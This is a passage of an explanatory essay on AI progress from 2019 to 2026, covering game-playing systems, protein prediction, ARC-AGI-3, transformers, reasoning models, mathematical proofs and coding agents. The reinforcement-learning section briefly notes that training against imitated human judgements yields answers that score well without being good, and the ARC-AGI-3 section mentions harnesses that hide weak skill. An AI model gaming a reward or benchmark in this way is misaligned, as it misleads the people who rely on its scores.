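Later successes came in more complex games, usually in simplified form. In April 2019 OpenAI Five won both its games against the reigning world champions at Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map they can only partly see. But the match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters and excluded items that let a player control several units at once, and the program received positions and health as numbers instead of reading them from the screen. It had trained by playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games against itself. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

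StarCraft II is a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army at the same time. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches made public in January 2019, playing one of the game's three races on a single map. It could also see everything its units saw at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. A new version that had to use the camera lost its one exhibition game. By October, a further version played all three races with a camera view and a cap on how fast it could act. It ranked above 99.8% of active players, although the best professionals were still better.

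In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so nobody can win by calculation alone. Meta's Cicero (November 2022) combined a language model with a planner. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversation, then chose a plan, and the language model wrote messages to fit it. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Turns lasted five minutes, which may have favoured Cicero.

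### A blind test of protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The sequence of amino acids is easy to read, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Biologists had been trying to compute the shape from the sequence for about half a century.

They also had an unusually good test. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. Teams receive only the sequences, submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured shapes. Nobody can have memorised the answers. The main score overlays the predicted shape on the real one and averages four percentages:

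$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_k$ is the percentage of amino acids within $k$ ångströms of their true position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in CASP, whose organisers informally treat about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement. Many biologists therefore called protein structure prediction largely solved, at least for single proteins. In the hardest category, the winning score was about 40 or lower for a decade until 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 had a median of 87.

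AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to compensate for a change at the other. The network builds a table of how each pair of positions relates, uses it to place the amino acids in space, and repeats the process several times, feeding the result back in each time. It learned to do this from about 170,000 known structures.

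The score rose from 40 to 87 out of 100 by 2020, which left at most 13 points to gain, so the last three years can account for little more than a fifth of the total rise on this measure. But AlphaFold 3, in May 2024, extended the method to proteins bound to DNA and to drug-like molecules, which the 2020 score didn't cover.

### Games that nobody has explained

All of these systems are narrow, meaning each does one kind of task. A general system can take on tasks its builders didn't prepare it for. DeepMind's methods make this distinction less clear because they were already fairly general. One design learned Go, chess and shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each of those games, as it did for each Atari game.

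François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure general skill directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of small turn-based puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal, so a player must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. At its launch in March 2026, people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, and every leading model scored under 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

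In one early failure, Claude Opus 4.7 identified within six moves the actions that turned a container and poured paint, but it did not infer that it had to line up the container before pouring. In another, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes many such cases, in which a model spent its moves following the rules of an old arcade game that the new one resembled.

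Scores then rose very fast. They depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A second type also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows too long.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
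| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published the first row's figures in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the September figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scores for November come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and the higher ones from ARC Prize. OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself, and The Decoder reported it in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI says the change of settings tripled its score, so part of the fivefold gap in that row probably has another cause.

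Chollet considers it fair to preserve a model's reasoning, because any customer can switch that setting on, but unfair to use software written for the benchmark. Such software can hide a lack of general skill. For example, Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

The scoring rule also exaggerates the later gains. The score for each level is the number of actions a good first-time human player needed, divided by the number the model needed, then squared and capped at 100%. A model that solves every level scores 1% if it uses ten times as many actions as the human, 25% if it uses twice as many, and 100% if it uses the same number. A model that scores 7.8% may therefore have solved more than 7.8% of the levels. The top result is still impressive, since GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

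Some of the rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, was the first of Anthropic's models whose developers could have known the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this score with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. When one of those games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. This comparison dates from July, though, and scores since then are far higher.

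Long video games test whether a model can pursue a goal over many thousands of moves. Pokémon has become the usual example. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three of the eight gym leaders who mark a player's progress, whereas a model from a year earlier couldn't leave the house where the story begins. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, using a harness that read map information from the game's memory. GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Language models have made nearly all their progress at such games in the last three years. However, children can finish these games too, and no specialist program had made them a famous challenge like Go.

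### A language model designs proteins

General models have also begun to do the work of specialised biology software. In November 2026 OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that would attach to five targets, most of them connected with cancer or immune disease. GPT-6.2 wrote code to produce the proteins' shapes. A specialised model then proposed amino acid sequences for them, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. A laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). More than half of those 35 bound to the same target, while another target had only one success.

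The 11% rate is hard to judge. The study that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher rates, but the rate depends on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing and on what they count as binding. On a computer test of building proteins around a required fragment, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%.

UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* mentions that some scientists suspect the models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI's best evidence against this is a pair of sequences that the model proposed for one new shape. They differed at 44 positions and both showed signs of binding, which makes plain copying less likely, at least in this case.

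OpenAI's internal model was weakest at the task AlphaFold 2 made famous, predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. It averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and anything below about 0.5 usually means the overall fold is wrong. A specialised model scored 0.93, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. Six years after AlphaFold 2, one of the most capable general models was still poor at this task without help, though it could presumably run a specialised program to get the answer.

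### Giving credit for breadth

People who hold the three-year claim can reply that Go and protein structure are the wrong things to count, because each took a team of specialists and a separate training run to produce a system that could do only one task. The recent advance, they would say, is that one system can do many tasks on request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* makes this argument for biology. It says researchers could switch the model from one protein task to another by changing the prompt, while specialised models need new software or more training to accept a new kind of information.

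The reply is strong. A thousand programs that each do one task have the same frontier as one program that does all thousand, but the single program is much more likely to handle a new task without anyone having to build something first.

One way to measure generality is to take a long, varied list of tasks, set a pass mark for each, and count how many the best *single* system passes at a given date, with no retraining and no software written for the task. A network trained by AlphaZero passes one. The count for general models depends heavily on the pass mark. With the mark at the level of a competent person, the general models of 2026 pass a vast number of tasks that no specialised system ever attempted. They may pass few of the tasks that made specialised systems famous if the mark is raised to the level of a world champion or AlphaFold 2.

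The measured growth in AI systems' breadth also depends on how tasks are listed. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned pictures and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. Counting each of those separately would put a large increase in breadth well before December 2023, although most were close variants of one another and Gato had trained on all of them. GPT-4 also showed breadth before that date, answering questions about law, chemistry and poetry in March 2023.

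ARC-AGI-3 uses tasks that no system has trained on, which avoids the problem of close variants and makes it better evidence of breadth than any number of Atari games. Scores on it rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, all within the last three years. But like other tests that every model failed when they were new, it doesn't measure whatever general skill GPT-4 already had.

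## Text, reasoning and mathematics

GPT-4's general skill came from training on one narrow task, predicting the next word. During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (The units are really tokens, which are common words or pieces of words.) The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more likely. Because the text itself supplies the correct next word, nobody has to label the data, and developers can train on trillions of words.

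Predicting the next word well takes knowledge and skills beyond grammar. A model that gives "Nairobi" a high probability after "The capital of Kenya is" must have stored that fact, and a model that can complete sums absent from its training text needs some way to add. To write, the model picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

### How a transformer links words

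Until 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which processed one word at a time and kept a running summary of the text. Information about early words tended to fade, and the steps couldn't run in parallel. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the transformer, in which each word can draw directly on the words before it through an operation called attention.

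Take the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", and suppose the model has reached "it". The network holds a long list of numbers for each word. From each list it computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query for "it" encodes what would help to interpret the word (here, a noun it could refer to), the key for "cat" encodes what kind of information "cat" has to offer, and the value for "cat" is that information. The network multiplies the query for "it" by each word's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into weights that sum to 100%. With invented numbers, the result might be:

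| Word | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.0 | 4% |
| cat | 3 | 20.1 | 73% |
| slept | 1 | 2.7 | 10% |
| because | 0 | 1.0 | 4% |
| it | 1 | 2.7 | 10% |

The network multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds the results to the list for "it", which now contains a good deal of information about the cat. When the model reaches "it was", that information makes "tired" a likelier continuation than "broken". In symbols, the result for a word with query $q$ is

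$$\sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of word $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in the query. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops long lists from producing extreme scores.

Large models repeat the attention operation thousands of times. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention operations in each, and every operation has its own weights, so one can link pronouns to nouns while another links verbs to their subjects. Between attention steps, a small ordinary network processes each word's list of numbers separately. During training, the computer can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics processors.

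### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-2 (February 2019) had 1.5 billion weights. It could write several paragraphs that stayed on one subject, but not reliably. Its best-known sample, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, took ten tries.

GPT-3 (May 2020) had 175 billion weights and could pick up a task from a few examples, with no further training. A user could type three English sentences with their French translations, add a fourth sentence in English, and get its French translation. This skill was patchy in arithmetic, where GPT-3, after a few examples, got about 80% of three-digit additions right but only 9% of five-digit ones.

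GPT-3 was also awkward to use, because it continued text instead of following instructions. A question might produce a list of similar questions. OpenAI changed this in early 2022 with training in three stages. First, people wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, people ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and a second network learned to give each answer a score $r$ such that

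$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The training had hardly made the small model more knowledgeable than the large one, so it must mostly have made existing abilities easier to use.

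ChatGPT (November 2022) let people use a model of this kind through a chat window. GPT-4 (March 2023) could write working programs of modest length, answer questions about pictures, and pass many professional exams. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model had scored in the bottom 10%. GPT-4 did poorly at competition mathematics. On the AMC 10, an American contest for pupils aged about 16 and under, it scored 30 points out of 150, below the 37.5 that a blank answer sheet would have earned at 1.5 points per unanswered question.

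### Rewarding answers that turn out right

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each word it writes, so it can do very little computation on a hard problem if it has to answer straight away. By 2022 researchers had found that models did better when they wrote out intermediate steps. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) was the first prominent model trained to do this at length. Such systems are called reasoning models.

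OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program checks only the final answer of each. If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt is then 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes every word of the right attempts more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. The model comes to double-check results and abandon dead ends more often because attempts that do so succeed more often. If all eight attempts are right, or all wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

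DeepSeek applied this to a model that had seen no human-written examples of long reasoning. The model's score on the AIME, a harder American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% while its solutions grew much longer.

A model can also use more computation by attempting the same problem repeatedly. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading non-reasoning model, averaged 12%.

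The method depends on fast, accurate marking. A program can compare two numbers or test a piece of software millions of times a day. Nobody has such a check for a legal strategy or a novel. Human judges are slow and disagree with one another. A network that imitates their judgements has flaws, and training with it will lead to answers that score well without being good. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported striking gains in fields where answers are easy to verify, largely without bigger training runs. In realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service, success rates were still below 40%.

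### Four tests, split at December 2023

MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, dates from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 86.4%, and Gemini Ultra 90.0% in December 2023. Guessing scores 25%, so models had already gained 65 of the 75 points above guessing when the three-year period began. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that about 6.5% of the questions have errors in their answer key. Not all of the remaining ten points are therefore available.

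GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, gives nearly the opposite result. When it was completed in late 2023, experts who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, and the best model scored 39%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the most dependable questions. Bengio and colleagues give 75% for the same month, probably because OpenAI had announced o3 but not yet released it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% in November 2025.

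| Test | Date of test | Best score by December 2023 | Later best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 90% | Above 90%, near the ceiling |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 88% (December 2024), 92% (November 2025) |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | – | 10% (January 2025), 25% (October 2025), 94% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | – | 5% (January 2025), 25% (October 2025), 37.5% (November 2025) |

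The 2025 figures for the last two tests come from Bengio and colleagues, except the November score, which Gemini 3 Pro achieved without tools. The 94% comes from the writer Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts in October 2026.

Measured from the score expected from guessing, 79% of the rise on GPQA Diamond up to November 2025 came after December 2023, whereas at least 87% of the possible rise on MMLU came before then. Both are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and their results differ mainly because GPQA is much harder. GPQA deserves more weight than the two newer tests because its writers chose questions that well-educated people from other fields got wrong, rather than questions that AI got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, which covers over 100 fields, includes only questions that leading models of 2024 got wrong, so its scores had to start near zero.

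### From school problems to Olympiad gold

Progress is easier to follow in mathematics because problems range widely in difficulty. In 2021, the best model tested on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, solved 6.9% of them. Gemini Ultra later scored 53.2%, and by September 2024, o1 solved 94.8% of a 500-problem sample.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, sets six new problems each year, each requiring a full proof and worth seven points. In 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof worked in Lean, the proof-checking language. DeepMind had converted about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained the system on them by reinforcement learning, as it had trained AlphaZero on board games, but rewarding valid proofs instead of wins. At the contest AlphaProof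 also generated millions of variants of the problem it was working on and trained on them, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). It solved the hardest problem, which only five of 609 contestants had solved. But experts had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the computation took days.

A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI announced the same score. Both models solved the five easier problems and failed the sixth, as nearly every contestant did, and would have tied for 27th place, according to Vatter's *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the Olympiad's president said the organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people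 had helped. The problems were new, though, so the models can't have memorised the answers. The result also showed that reasoning training could extend a little beyond the answers that are easiest to check, because a written proof is harder to mark than a number.

AI systems still could not do most mathematical research. In 2025 mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. In this DeepMind system, a language model writes many programs, keeps the best and varies them again. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the project, thought an expert could have obtained any one of those results in a few months.

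### The theorems of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved a problem about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. The mathematician Noga Alon called the solution spectacular (The Washington Post, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). In June mathematicians gave several models ten new research-level questions, and the best model got six or seven basically right (Howlett, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, 2026).

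On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 agents, which are models running in a loop with tools, worked together for 88 hours and found a flow that does. Another model then wrote the proof in Lean in 17 hours. The computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to build such a flow from an infinite sequence of layers. Their construction needed an external force that was not smooth, and the agents found a way around this requirement.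 Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians have argued over whether the proof answers the original question.

On 26 October OpenAI released two more major results. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has $n$ switches and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them, and the task is to find a setting that meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes $2^n$ attempts. Researchers had faster methods, but the hypothesis was that each extra switch must always multiply the work by at least some fixed factor above 1. OpenAI's AI found a method for which this factor shrinks towards 1 as the puzzle grows. The proof came with a Lean check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people evidently understood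 this result quickly. Anthropic also posted a refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

The other result was a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November. That month, a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. The committee's approval matters because Lean can't check whether a formal definition captures what physicists mean by the theory.

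### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers thin out gradually. Near a number $t$, about one number in $\ln t$ is prime, and adding up these densities gives an estimate of how many primes lie below any limit. For one million the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that for any limit $x$ above about 2,700, the error is less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

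This allows an error of 550 at one million. At one trillion it allows about 1.1 million, when the true count is 37.6 billion.

Bernhard Riemann connected the primes with a function that begins as an infinite sum:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Here $s$ is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and mathematicians extend the function to values of $s$ where the sum has no finite value. He hypothesized that the function equals zero only where the real part of $s$ is ½, apart from easily understood exceptions at negative even numbers, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) explains. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the count of primes, and the wave grows like $x$ raised to the zero's real part. If every real part is ½, the waves all grow like $\sqrt{x}$ and the error stays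 small.

Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was uneven. In August 2026 a research version of Claude tried to prove it and failed, but raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than a week before. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Levent Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis came six weeks later.

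Alpöge and Claude collaborated on the proof. Alpöge wrote that he had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero many times over at each solution he wanted to count. The polynomial's degree limits how many zeros it can have, which in turn limits the number of solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero many times over. Claude suggested applying an operation called a theta lift about $\sqrt{X}$ times in a row when studying the primes up to $X$, with each lift imitating one repetition of the zero.

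One central idea is a conflict between high divisibility and small size, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A much simpler example shows how such a conflict can prove something: a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,024 and 1,024 must be zero.

The proof was far too long for anyone to referee in the usual way. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, tests each step against basic logical rules. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four criteria for trusting a Lean proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the Lean community's joint statement, which goes through them. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code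 and got the same output. Two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, so a bug in one would be unlikely to affect them all. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof.

### What a solved problem is worth

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A famous problem was a landmark because solving it usually required new ideas, which others then simplified and taught. The medallists argued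 that if companies use such problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions, the solutions come without those ideas or explanations, and often without credit to the people whose work they build on.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. The human-made proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

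The Riemann proof gives each side some support. When it appeared, Buzzard remarked that mathematicians knew it was correct but didn't know what it was. Alpöge withheld the written version, which he had put at more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. But five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof's 17 million lines of code to 76,000. *Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, with help from three AI systems, has drafted a 265-page explanation, which still has gaps. So mathematicians do seem to be starting to understand the proof after the fact, partly with the help of AI.

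The medallists' point also affects how to measure AI. When a person proves a famous theorem, the proof is good evidence of other abilities, such as explaining an argument or choosing a fruitful question, because these usually go together in people. They may not go together in AI, so a list of solved problems is firm evidence that AI can solve problems but weaker evidence that it can do the rest of mathematics.

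### How much of this was new

Most ingredients of the reasoning models existed by December 2023. The models are transformers, their training starts with next-word prediction, and GPT-4 could already work in steps when asked. In 2025 researchers at Tsinghua University compared several models before and after reasoning training. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the originals solved as many or more when given hundreds. Training seemed mainly to increase how often the models found good solutions they could already produce. The models tested were well below the frontier, however, and had far less of this training than those of 2026.

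Being right more often can still make an enormous difference. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.99%, it will succeed about nine times in ten. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, so this calculation is crude, but it shows how steady improvement in one skill could make a nearly impossible task routine.

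It is harder to settle whether the models also produce new ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combined many things people had already toyed with, while the full proof seemed to use completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough (Hindustan Times quotes both).

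The method looks like an extension of GPT-4's, but in practice the result was a new ability. GPT-4 scored lower on a school mathematics contest than a blank answer sheet would have, and it is hard to believe that it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis in any affordable number of attempts. Before December 2023, language models had contributed almost nothing to research mathematics, so the three-year claim is very probably true for this kind of work on any scale.

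## Coding agents

Programming, like mathematics, suits language models because a computer can check the work. AI developers also have a huge amount of public code to train on. Between 2021 and 2026, AI went from finishing a programmer's line of code to rewriting programs of half a million lines.

### From a line to a function

Code editors had long been able to complete a half-typed name. In 2021 OpenAI trained GPT-3-style models further on public code to make Codex. GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, used Codex in an assistant called Copilot, which it announced that June and opened to the public a year later, according to Thoughtworks' *GitHub Copilot and me*. Copilot sends the model the code around the cursor, and the model predicts what comes next, as it would with prose. The programmer accepts the suggestion with one key or keeps typing. Completion remained Copilot's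 most widely used feature even after GitHub added chat and agents, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*.

Codex could also write a short function from a description. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured this with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. One problem is to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, according to *AutoTest* (2024). People wrote the problems by hand because the GitHub code that models train on already includes solutions to many existing exercises.

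Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none. When Codex made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt worked on 70.2% of them. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) explains the usual measure, pass@k, which is the share of problems where at least one of $k$ attempts passes every test. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one works is

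$$1-(1-p)^k$$

so a 5% chance per attempt becomes 99% over 100 attempts. The extra attempts are only useful to someone who can tell which one worked, and in programming that usually means running tests.

In 2023 Noah Shinn and colleagues built Reflexion, which had GPT-4 write its own tests, run them and revise its answer. It solved 91% of HumanEval, a benchmark of short, self-contained functions. Gemini Ultra scored 74.4% that December in a single attempt, without testing or revising its answer. At most nine percentage points were left to gain after 2023, so the claim that most progress came in the last three years is false for this kind of task.

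### How an agent fixes a bug

Most programming is changing existing code, and the hard part is often finding the right place to change. A language model can only produce text, so it needs a harness to find and change code. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that gathers the relevant material, offers the model tools and runs the loop of requests and results. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search for a certain word. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request.

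One real bug was in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. A user reported that Django's check on usernames accepted a name with a line break at the end. An agent might fix it like this:

1. It searches the project for "UsernameValidator", the name in the report, and finds the file that defines the check.
2. It reads the file, which contains two versions of the check, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets. Both use a pattern that ends in a dollar sign.
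3. It writes a short script that tries the name "alice" followed by a line break. Django accepts the name, which confirms the bug. In Python's patterns, a dollar sign matches the end of the text but also the point just before a final line break.
4. It replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. Suppose it does this in the first version and overlooks the second.
5. It runs the script on both versions. The second still accepts the bad name, so the agent corrects that one too.
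6. It runs the project's existing tests to make sure that ordinary usernames still work, and submits the changed lines.

A model that had to answer in one go would have submitted an incomplete fix at step 4. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now starts work 50% faster* (2026), Copilot's agent works in much the same way, making changes on a rented machine, running the tests and then uploading the result.

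### Scores on real bug reports

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned reported software issues into a benchmark. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged into the code, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and dropped every case where no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

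In each task, the model gets the report, which averages 195 words, and the project as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. The human fix changed 33 lines on average. The model doesn't see the tests. Its fix counts as correct only if it passes both the tests that failed until the human fix and the tests that already passed. There are typically about 50 tests in the second group, and they catch damage to the rest of the program.

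When the benchmark launched in October 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The score was low partly because the models weren't working as agents. They had one attempt, couldn't run anything, and saw only the files that a keyword search chose. With room for 27,000 tokens, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half the tasks. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. In April 2024 the Princeton group behind the benchmark released SWE-agent, a harness that let a model search, edit and run code. With it, the same November 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 1.3% to 12.5%.

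Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had programmers review 1,699 tasks and published 500 good ones in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Leading models solved about half of these by early 2025. The top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

### How the tests wore out

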